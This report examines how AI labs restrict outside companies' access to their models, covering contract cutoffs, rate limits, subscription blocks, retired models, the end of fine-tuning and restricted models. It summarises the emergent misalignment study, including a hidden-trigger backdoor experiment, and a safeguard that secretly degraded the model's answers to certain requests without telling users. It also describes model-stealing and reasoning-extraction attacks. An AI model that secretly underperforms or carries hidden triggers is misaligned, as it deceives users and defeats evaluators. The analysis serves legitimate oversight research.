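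OpenAI temporarily extended Cursor's access past the planned November 12 cutoff, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on December 2, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build that week, and the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The companies disclosed no financial terms. OpenAI said that technical progress by the two teams had made the agreement possible, and that it put stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

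The notice may have been partly a bargaining move. If OpenAI had let the deadline pass, it would have lost its right to cancel over the purchase and with it much of its leverage over the new owner. Giving notice preserved that right while the two sides talked. The threat still did harm, even though OpenAI never carried it out. Cursor had to do without OpenAI's new models, and developers had about 11 weeks to prepare for a shutoff that didn't come.

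### When the owner decides

Change-of-control clauses matter most where the supplier can't easily end the contract another way, as under OpenAI's 2025 standard terms. Anthropic and Google can end their standard contracts without a reason, so a startup on those terms could lose access after being sold even if its contract doesn't mention a sale.

The risk of a cutoff makes a startup worth less to some buyers than to others. If a bank or a retailer buys a coding startup, the labs that supply its models have little reason to object. If a lab buys it, the other labs may stop supplying it, and the buyer has to value the startup without the customers who came for those labs' models. Labs are also among the most likely buyers of AI startups. Windsurf's case was worse because it lost its supply when the press reported an offer, before any buyer had paid for the company.

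Companies that test models could also lose access. OpenAI has moved to acquire Promptfoo, whose red-teaming software also works on other labs' models. Those labs could object, as Kaplan did over Windsurf, that they would be supplying OpenAI. They would have another reason to object, since such software produces a record of a model's weaknesses.

Anthropic has gone furthest in basing access on ownership. In September 2025 it barred companies controlled by owners in places where it does not sell its models, such as China, wherever the companies themselves operate. The ban explicitly covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. If a Chinese company owns 40% of a startup in Singapore, the startup doesn't meet the 50% test, though the broader wording about control could still cover it. If that stake rises to 60%, the startup loses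 access to Claude, even if its product, staff and conduct stay the same.

Anthropic said it made the change because such companies may be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and could use Claude to advance their own models, including through distillation. Under the rule, Anthropic does not have to prove misuse in each case, but it also excludes companies that would never have misused Claude. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

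### When a cutoff pays

Kaplan and OpenAI gave reasons related to trust and future relations. A lab that sells its own version of a customer's product also has a simpler motive, which is to win the customer's users.

Suppose that a startup's product runs on a lab's model and that the lab sells a similar product. Let *a* be the lab's monthly margin on each of the startup's users through the API, meaning the revenue from that user minus the cost of serving them. Let *p* be its monthly margin on each user of its own product. If the lab cuts the startup off, it loses *a* for every user. A share *s* of the users move to the lab's product, and each of them brings in *p*. The cutoff pays when

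*s* × *p* > *a*, which is the same as *s* > *a* / *p*.

The number of users cancels out, so in this simple version a large customer is no safer than a small one. If the lab earns $6 per user through the API (*a*) and $15 per user on its own product (*p*), both invented numbers, the threshold is 40%. That is hard to reach when cutting off a code editor, because most users can pick another model from the same menu. If the lab earns less per user on its own product than through the API, the threshold is above 100% and winning users can never justify a cutoff. A lab that sells cheap subscriptions to gain market share may be in that position for a while.

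Some users will keep paying the lab through their own API keys. A lab that is short of capacity can also sell the capacity that departing users free up. But the lab's remaining customers may conclude that they could be cut off next and move some of their business elsewhere. The table adds these effects for a startup with 100,000 users, of whom 30% move to the lab's product and 20% bring their own keys. It assumes the lab earns $5 million a month in margin from its other API customers. These figures are also invented.

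| Effect of the cutoff | Change in the lab's monthly margin | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| API sales to the startup end (100,000 × $6) | −$600,000 | −$600,000 |
| 30,000 users move to the lab's product at $15 | +$450,000 | −$150,000 |
| 20,000 users bring their own keys at $6 | +$120,000 | −$30,000 |
| The lab resells the capacity of the other 50,000 users at $6 | +$300,000 | +$270,000 |
| Other API customers move 4% of their business elsewhere | −$200,000 | +$70,000 |

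Capacity makes the biggest difference. If the lab has idle machines, the fourth row is zero and the cutoff loses money. If it was already turning customers away, it loses nothing on the users who leave entirely, because other customers replace them at the same margin. Leaving reputation aside, the condition then reduces to *s* × (*p* − *a*) > 0, which holds if any users move to the lab's own product and that product earns more than the API for the same amount of computing. Kaplan's mention of scarce capacity is therefore compatible with a commercial motive, since dropping a competitor costs a lab least during a shortage.

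Damage to a lab's reputation can offset what it gains from a cutoff. In the example, the gain disappears if the other customers move more than 5.4% of their business elsewhere. This loss depends on how many other customers are watching and how easily they can switch, but hardly on the startup's size. A lab therefore has the least to gain from a conspicuous cutoff of a small company.

### How the cases compare with the formula

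Competition for users explains little of what the labs did. Claude Code competed with Windsurf, Cursor, Devin and Copilot, yet Anthropic supplied all but Windsurf with Claude 4 from the first day. It also restored Windsurf's access in July, when Claude Code still competed with Windsurf and Windsurf's new owner sold a competing agent. The obvious change since June was that OpenAI was no longer about to own Windsurf.

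An expected sale to a rival lab matters because it shortens the time over which the supplier can expect to earn *a*. OpenAI would presumably have steered Windsurf's users toward its own models, so Anthropic could not count on the API revenue for long. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity and had other uses for it. Kaplan's preference for lasting customers fits this reading.

The formula does not apply to OpenAI's and xAI's own use of Claude. Engineers at a rival lab who lose API access to Claude can't switch to Claude Code, because Anthropic objects to their using that too. In both cases Anthropic gave up revenue and could gain only slower or less well-equipped rivals in return. The ban on Chinese-owned companies is similar. Some of them may have competed with Anthropic, but Anthropic could not win their business for its own products, because the ban covered those too.

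If Truell's 5% is right, OpenAI had little revenue at stake in Cursor's case, but for the same reason it had few users to win for Codex, its own coding agent. The own-key route would have preserved part of the revenue. The December agreement is evidence that OpenAI worried more about copying than about competition for users, since stricter rules on outputs don't move developers to Codex. But the undisclosed financial terms may also have mattered.

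Anthropic's support for Cursor is harder to reconcile with its treatment of Windsurf. SpaceX bought Cursor to compete with Claude Code and other products, so Anthropic was now supplying a rival lab, which Kaplan had called odd. In January, Anthropic had blocked xAI's engineers from using Claude in Cursor. Anthropic has not explained the difference in these terms, but several circumstances had changed.

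By August 2026, Anthropic had an ongoing partnership with SpaceX, as Shah and Kalia noted, and cutting off Cursor would have put it at risk. Anthropic had no comparable partnership with OpenAI to protect in June 2025. OpenAI's departure also made Cursor a better customer, since developers who lost GPT models would need a replacement and Cursor already offered Claude. If Anthropic had left at the same time, many of them would probably have tried Grok or Gemini inside Cursor before they considered Claude Code, so *s* would have been low and the loss of API sales large. Brown's public promise, made within hours, also gave every other API customer a reason to consider Anthropic the more dependable supplier. This was valuable publicity for Anthropic, which had some trust to regain after the Windsurf cutoff.

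The labs' margins are not public, and a handful of cases is too few to show how much each motive mattered. None of the four companies lost access merely because it was a startup whose product overlapped with a lab's. That is mildly reassuring for independent startups, but these cases are known because the companies were famous. A small startup that loses access may get no coverage, and if it uses OpenAI's models, its contract may forbid it from announcing a suspension.

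### The labs' case

Labs have good reasons to want the freedom to cut off rivals and the customers they buy. Musk's admission shows that at least one rival did train on a competitor's outputs despite the contract, so the fear of copying is realistic. The risk grows when a rival lab owns the customer. A code editor handles its users' requests and the model's answers, so an owner that trains models has the means and a motive to collect them. The supplier can forbid this, but it can't inspect the other company's systems. If it waits for proof, the rival may finish training first.

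Companies also do not ordinarily have to supply their rivals. A lab that spends billions of dollars on a model would benefit less from it if every competitor could use it to build the next one, and most businesses would recognize Kaplan's position. Competition law may still set limits for a supplier as important as a frontier lab.

These arguments support some cutoffs better than others. The worry about copying applies to a rival lab and to a startup that a rival owns. For Windsurf, which was still independent when it lost access, copying by a rival owner was only a future risk. The worry also doesn't always require a quick cutoff. OpenAI left its existing models in Cursor for months after deciding that it could not trust the owner. A lab that withholds only its newest model protects what a rival would most like to copy while letting the startup's users keep working. In Cursor's case, the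 notice period and the extension also gave the two companies time to negotiate protections that OpenAI could accept, an opportunity that Windsurf didn't have with less than a week.

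## Rate limits, price changes and retired models

A lab can change what a startup can do with its models without amending the contract, by changing rate limits, prices or API features, or by retiring models. Most of these changes apply to all customers and have ordinary reasons, such as scarce computing capacity, but they can still stop a product or an evaluation.

### How the labs set rate limits

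A rate limit caps how much a customer can send to a model, or receive from it, in a minute. Labs count both requests and tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens for each group of models. A customer's allowance refills continuously, so Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request per second. Anthropic does not guarantee enough capacity for customers to reach these caps.

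The caps depend on the customer's usage tier. A new Anthropic customer may begin in the Evaluation tier, below the published limits, and move up through Start, Build and Scale. A customer that needs more than Scale allows has to negotiate higher limits. Anthropic assigns tiers automatically, based on usage history and "account standing", but does not say how much usage is enough or what harms a customer's standing. This makes it hard for a red-teaming company, whose normal traffic resembles an attack, to tell whether its work could count against it.

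OpenAI's paid tiers are Build, Launch and Grow, and customers move up automatically as their total credit purchases increase. The software vendor Respan puts the threshold for the top tier at $500. OpenAI says it sets limits to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage server load.

Limits can also change quickly in customers' favor. Willison (2025) noted in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* that OpenAI raised the entry-tier limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute in September 2025.

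### What a large evaluation takes

A startup that tests a model on 50,000 prompts, and samples five answers to each because answers vary, makes 250,000 requests. If prompts average 500 tokens and answers average 1,000, including any reasoning, the test uses 125 million input tokens and 250 million output tokens.

Anthropic's Start tier limits Claude Fable 5.1 to 100,000 output tokens a minute, so the test takes 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours. If only the request cap applied, it would take about an hour.

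OpenAI, by contrast, counts each request as the larger of the prompt's estimated length and the maximum answer length the customer has set. If the startup allows answers of up to 4,000 tokens to avoid cutting off long ones, the test counts as a billion tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit of one million tokens a minute on the lowest paid tier. At that rate, the test would take about 17 hours.

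The table applies the same assumptions to each lab's three standard tiers and uses the prices listed in Anthropic's *Pricing* and on OpenAI's model page. Both labs charge half as much for batch processing, in which the customer submits requests in bulk and waits for the results.

| Model | Time on lowest tier | Time on middle tier | Time on highest tier | Standard cost | Batch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
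| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42 hours | 14 hours | 5 hours | $13,750 | $6,875 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | $5,500 | $2,750 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour | $13,750 | $6,875 |

The limits for GPT-6 Astra's highest tier would allow the test to finish in 25 minutes. But OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, and it may reject requests if traffic grows faster, even within the limits. At that pace, the test would take about an hour.

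None of these times would seriously delay a startup, but Anthropic's spending caps could. A Start customer can spend $500 a month and a Build customer $1,000. Once a customer reaches its cap, the API stops working until the first of the next month. On the Start tier, the Fable 5.1 test would stop after about 90 minutes and 1,800 prompts. Even at batch prices, the full test would take 14 months on Start and seven on Build. The Scale tier's cap of $200,000 removes the problem, so the delay depends on how soon Anthropic moves the startup to a higher tier or agrees to raise its cap.

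OpenAI also approves a monthly usage limit for each organization, but its tier system is easier for a new tester with money, because buying enough credit for this test would itself put the startup past Respan's threshold. On the lowest tier, a customer can queue only three million input tokens of GPT-6 Astra batches at a time, so it would have to submit this test in 42 installments.

There is no evidence that either lab uses its tiers against critics. But a lab that can raise limits at its discretion can favor some testers over others without refusing anyone access.

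### Prices and discounts

Prices per token have mostly fallen. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic retired in August 2026, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic announced a cut from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40, and GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper than GPT-6 Astra by the same amount. Running the test above on either Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $11,000.

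A lab can also raise a customer's costs by withdrawing a discount. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company is winding down Flex, which halves the price for customers who accept slower processing, and won't add it to new models. Batch processing is still half price, but it doesn't suit an agent that needs each answer before it can take the next step. OpenAI discounts such work on GPT-6.2 Astra by 30% for customers who can wait two hours and by 40% for those who can wait eight.

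### Claude subscriptions in other companies' tools

The steepest cost increases of 2026 came when Anthropic blocked a cheap way of using Claude. Its Pro and Max subscriptions cover use of Claude, including Claude Code, within certain limits for a flat monthly fee, which was up to $200 at the time. OpenCode, a free coding agent that competes with Claude Code, let its users log in with these subscriptions by making its requests to Anthropic's servers look like Claude Code's.

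In January 2026, Anthropic blocked people from using their Claude subscriptions in unauthorized outside tools such as OpenCode. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said these tools caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, VentureBeat reported. Anthropic's filters also banned some users by mistake, and the company began reversing those bans. OpenCode could still use Claude through the paid API, and it soon launched a $200 plan that reportedly used that route. Its creator also announced that OpenAI's subscribers could use their plans inside OpenCode in the future.

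In February, Anthropic's documentation prohibited using subscription logins in any other product. After an outcry, the company said nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*. But on April 4, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans' allowances with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can run all day, browsing the web and answering messages. Subscribers could still use OpenClaw with an API key or by buying "extra usage", both of which charge by consumption.

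Some users reported that their costs rose 10- to 50-fold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). To soften the change, Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and API.

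The cost problem was real. The Next Web estimated that one OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of API capacity. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed tool and then locking out open source. Although the timing looked suspicious, the policy can be explained without retaliation for his move to OpenAI in February, because Anthropic had already blocked OpenCode in January.

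There is better evidence that the policy favored Claude Code, even if Anthropic only wanted to protect its capacity. One developer quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices. Anthropic sold that usage to Claude Code subscribers for $200, while a rival tool had to pay the API price. Even a more efficient rival would struggle to make up a fivefold difference.

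Anthropic then partly retreated. In May it planned to give subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside tools from June 15, worth $20 on Pro and $100 or $200 on Max, according to Zed, a code editor affected by the change. Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* does not mention OpenClaw, but it states that third-party apps still draw on subscription limits, which is hard to reconcile with the April block. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans.

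Anthropic does not let developers offer Claude logins in their own products or send users' requests through subscription accounts, and it may enforce this without notice. However, a startup can host an unmodified copy of Claude Code and let each user sign in. A product that calls Claude directly needs an API key, so a business plan that relies on customers' flat-rate subscriptions is unsafe.

### Retired models

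Anthropic retires old models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Its minimum notice is 60 days. Customers had about six months' notice before it retired Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but every retirement it has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days. It also gives each current model an earliest possible retirement date, usually a year after release, which helps startups plan.

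OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialized versions. Previews may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI gave the promised six months for GPT-5, which shuts down on December 11, 2026. But on October 14, 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, only three months later. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice for the shorter period.

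When a model is retired, a startup with a product has to test a replacement and adjust its prompts. This can be expensive, but the replacement is often better and cheaper. A company that tests models can no longer repeat its own results. Suppose it had reported in October 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave dangerous help in 3% of attempts. Anthropic retired that model from its API on November 30. The company would still have its transcripts, but if someone objected that its prompts were unusual, it couldn't try others. Anthropic still has the weights and could rerun the test privately. In a dispute, only Anthropic, the company being criticized, could produce new evidence, unless a cloud provider still offered the model.

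Researchers also can't apply new methods to retired models. If a better test for deception appears in 2027, they won't be able to learn whether Sonnet 4.5 would have failed it, or whether its successors have improved.

Anthropic has made the strongest public commitment to limit this loss. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, though this doesn't give outsiders access to them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the commitment a step beyond anything he had seen from other labs.

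Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to API customers. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says it intends to grant these requests liberally, but it does not promise the same for other models. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. They have to ask its sales team, which suggests this option is meant for large customers.

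### Token probabilities and reasoning text

Labs have also withheld information that their APIs could return. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a tester who can see these probabilities can measure rare behavior with few requests. If a model has a 0.1% chance of beginning a harmful answer with a particular word, the tester can read that chance from one request. Without the probabilities, the tester needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the word even once, so rate limits and prices matter more when a lab removes this feature.

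Labs have a security reason to restrict these probabilities. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used them to recover the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Later that year, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, with an API that returned no token probabilities.

OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning, the text that the model writes before it answers, and showed users a summary. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons, alongside user experience and keeping the reasoning useful for monitoring. A rival could train its own model on the raw text. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in full in February 2025, but began summarizing long reasoning with Claude 4 that May and told developers who needed the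 full reasoning to contact its sales team.

A summary of a model's reasoning is usually enough for someone who wants to follow an answer. It is a poor substitute for the full text when a tester wants to know whether the model suspected a test or considered deceiving the user, because it can leave out the one sentence that shows this. A separate problem arises when a lab limits the answers themselves without telling the user.

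### Fine-tuning and the emergent misalignment study

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. From May 7, 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer create fine-tuning jobs, and from July 2, the same applied to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until the platform closes in January 2027. A model trained on the last day would be usable for little more than a week, because OpenAI will then retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the only base models still on its fine-tuning price list. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several other models were already due to shut down on October 23, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

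OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 need less fine-tuning because they follow instructions much better, according to an email that Tessl quoted. That is a plausible business reason for closing fine-tuning, and the closure applies to every customer. But the reason applies only to people who fine-tune to improve a product, while a researcher may fine-tune a model to see what goes wrong.

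The big labs offer limited alternatives to OpenAI's fine-tuning. Microsoft kept fine-tuning of GPT-4o open on Foundry for customers who had started by March 31, 2026, and planned to run the resulting models until March 31, 2027, more than two months longer than OpenAI. Anthropic's price list includes no fine-tuning. Amazon introduced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock in 2024, but Anthropic has since retired that model from its own API. Google removed the last tunable model from its Gemini API in May 2025 and directed customers to its cloud platform instead.

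*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) is the best-known example of what researchers could do with such a service. Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

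The researchers also ran controls to find the cause. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The insecure code alone therefore could not explain the result, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter. In another experiment, they trained a model to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have missed the problem.

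Prompting the unmodified GPT-4o would not have revealed this, because the effect came from fine-tuning. The study also found it in open-weight models, including one from Alibaba's Qwen family, so research on the mechanism can continue without OpenAI. But the effect was weaker in the open models, and its strength in GPT-4o made the finding urgent for companies fine-tuning OpenAI's models. OpenAI's researchers investigated it within months and linked it to particular patterns in a model's internal activity.

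The study also gives labs a security reason to restrict fine-tuning, since it shows that a customer can make a model broadly harmful with a small, narrow set of examples. OpenAI did not give that reason for closing its fine-tuning service, and there is no sign that it wanted to prevent embarrassing research. But because GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning, a startup that wants to know whether six thousand bad examples would make that model broadly harmful too has to ask OpenAI for special access or wait for OpenAI to publish the answer.

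## Restrictions on the strongest models

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to offer to everyone. It gave the model to selected organizations, about 150 of them according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Until then, a startup with an API account and enough money could usually buy the best model a lab had released. Access to the strongest models now also depends on who the customer is and what they ask.

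### One model under two names

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which have the same weights. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to members of Project Glasswing, the program Anthropic had set up for the April preview. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers that stop the main model from answering risky requests. In a process called fallback, Anthropic's apps pass flagged requests to a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user.

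Anthropic said at the launch that it had deliberately set the classifiers to be cautious, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The next day, even the question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

On the API, a flagged request returns a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers that every call needs this setting. It adds that once a conversation has fallen back, later turns can go straight to Opus with no marker in the answer, and only the usage record reliably shows which model replied. A tester who overlooks this may publish a score for Fable that partly measures Opus.

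Anthropic updated both models in September and again in November. Fable 5.2, the current version, sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic has also loosened some restrictions. Since version 5.1, any Fable user can use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though it still won't build attacks that exploit them.

OpenAI has a similar split. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which began in February 2026, gives verified users fewer refusals on security work. OpenAI also has a separate model for this work, GPT-6 Cyber. In a table comparing Fable 5.2 with its rivals, Anthropic listed OpenAI's cybersecurity score under that model and its other scores under GPT-6 Astra.

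### Who gets Mythos

Organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programs, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The announcement sets no minimum size, so a three-person firm that defends hospital networks can apply, but a startup that studies whether models deceive their users works in neither field. Approval relaxes only the safeguards for the approved field, so a company approved for biology doesn't get the hacking abilities.

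Some safety organizations have tested these models by arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports its safety tests, credits outside testing by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Andon Labs, a startup that created a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. A small company can get access, but Anthropic chooses its testers, and a startup it doesn't know has no comparable application form. Labs' research programs for outsiders fill part of this gap.

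Without such an arrangement, a tester can examine Fable's filters but not everything the model can do without them. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers passed the work to Opus. Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers with biological and chemical weapons. An outsider who has only Fable can't check whether that conclusion is right or understates the risk.

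The tiers also affect competition. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, it ran on Mythos 5.1 and was available to every customer on the Claude Enterprise plan. A startup with its own code scanner competes with that product, but has to build on a more restricted model unless it passes verification. Fable can now find vulnerabilities in source code for all users, which narrows the gap between the models, but Anthropic still decides how large that gap is.

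A customer's history may matter even within the public tier. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it is reducing false alarms partly by considering "account trust signals", which it doesn't list. Two startups that send the same prompt could in principle get answers from different models.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Fable 5 also had a restriction that Anthropic mentioned only in the system card, on page 13 of 319. It applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". The card's examples were pretraining pipelines, which prepare and feed in data for the first and largest stage of training; distributed training infrastructure, which spreads the work over many chips; and chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

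Fable would not refuse such a request or pass it to Opus. It would give a worse answer, and Anthropic would not tell the user. The card named three methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for example by adding an instruction to keep the answer general.
- Steering vectors change the model's internal activations while it works. Engineers find a pattern of activity associated with some behavior, then add or subtract it to make that behavior stronger or weaker.
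- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone, so that flagged requests go to a slightly different model.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The separate figure of 5% of sessions is for the visible safeguards. If the affected organizations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer (0.03% divided by 0.1%). They were probably heavier users than average, which would lower that share, but a startup that builds training tools could still have found the model unreliable for much of its work.

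A developer could easily have missed these restrictions. The guide by Bricken and colleagues, released the same day as the model, lists three kinds of blocked request: offensive hacking, biology, and attempts to extract the model's thinking.

### The objections and the reversal

Researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that the rule would hamper people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

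In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its model, and found the visible fallbacks for hacking and biology frustrating but consistent. He objected that Anthropic chose to mislead its users when it could have used a visible classifier for AI research as well. He argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is itself misaligned, and said he could no longer trust it for his own work.

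Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai criticized the restriction itself. He wrote that if the aim is to slow down AI that improves AI, the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic had done the opposite, leaving its own researchers free to use the model. This is a good objection to any claim that the safeguard would slow frontier research. But Anthropic's stated concern was narrower: that other developers might more quickly build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. A lab can hold that view while continuing its own research. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was uncertain how severe the risk was.

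Anthropic ended the secrecy late on June 10, the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API users would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." The next day it rewrote the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for originally hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust and takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard gives attackers no feedback, so Anthropic could target it more narrowly, release the model sooner and disturb fewer innocent users. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and Anthropic warned after the reversal that users might see more false alarms.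 However, the lack of feedback also prevents honest customers from noticing or reporting mistakes.

Anthropic kept the restriction, although Willison would have preferred the company to drop it entirely. The contract already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and Anthropic described the safeguard as a way to enforce that rule against those most willing to break it. A heading in the revised card still refers to the first version as "competitive use safeguards", so the critics had grounds for suspecting a commercial motive, though Anthropic may also have been sincerely worried about safety.

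### The accusations of copying

Anthropic bases part of its case on alleged distillation by Chinese labs. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on them. When it launched Fable 5, it again cited large-scale attempts in authoritarian countries to distill Claude's abilities, and argued that the resulting models might be released without proper safeguards.

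Lambert wrote that Anthropic had not disclosed enough for outsiders to fully believe this account, or explained why it couldn't prevent the copying. He suspected that the labs were tricking Claude into revealing its hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and that Anthropic could not stop this completely without making the model much less intelligent. He had little sympathy for Anthropic's wish for government action if the labs were only paying for ordinary answers in breach of the terms.

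The accusations still help explain why a lab would look for safeguards that don't depend on knowing the customer. A ban on Chinese-owned companies doesn't stop someone who opens an account under a false name. The reported figures also average only about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a modest evaluation requires, so a filter that looks for copying at that volume will have trouble distinguishing it from honest testing.

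Fable's classifiers screen for attempts to extract the model's reasoning, such as prompts that ask Claude to repeat its reasoning word for word. The newer Opus models block such attempts outright. A tester might send the same prompt to check whether the reasoning a model reports matches the reasoning it used.

### The rule since June

For Fable 5 and 5.1, the restriction covers what Anthropic calls a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and kernels (low-level programs that run on such chips) for certain non-standard hardware. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says its apps will show a notice after each fallback to another model. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent can lose access to Fable partway through a job because of a document it opened.

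Anthropic has since added a similar classifier to Opus 5.5, the model it recommends for most everyday work, with Opus 5 as the fallback. The product page for Fable 5.2 describes the fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology but doesn't mention frontier development. Anthropic has probably kept the frontier development restriction for Fable 5.2, since it applies to the weaker Opus 5.5.

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. By September, it was charging for such requests in biology, distillation and frontier development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A red-teaming company that sends thousands of these requests now has to pay for them even when they are blocked.

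### How a tester could detect a hidden change

Testers can count and report visible refusals, but a hidden restriction shows them only a poor answer, which could mean that the model is weak, the prompt was bad, or the lab interfered. This was a problem with the first version of Fable's safeguard because whether models can speed up AI research is a major safety question. An outsider who tried to measure it would have sent the kind of request for which Anthropic was weakening the answers, and would have concluded that Fable was less capable, and so less dangerous, than it was.

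Statistics can reveal a hidden change if the tester runs enough trials. Suppose a model normally succeeds at 80% of some set of tasks, and weakening lowers this to 70%. The tester runs *n* trials on the normal model and *n* on the suspect one. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the usual approximation is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

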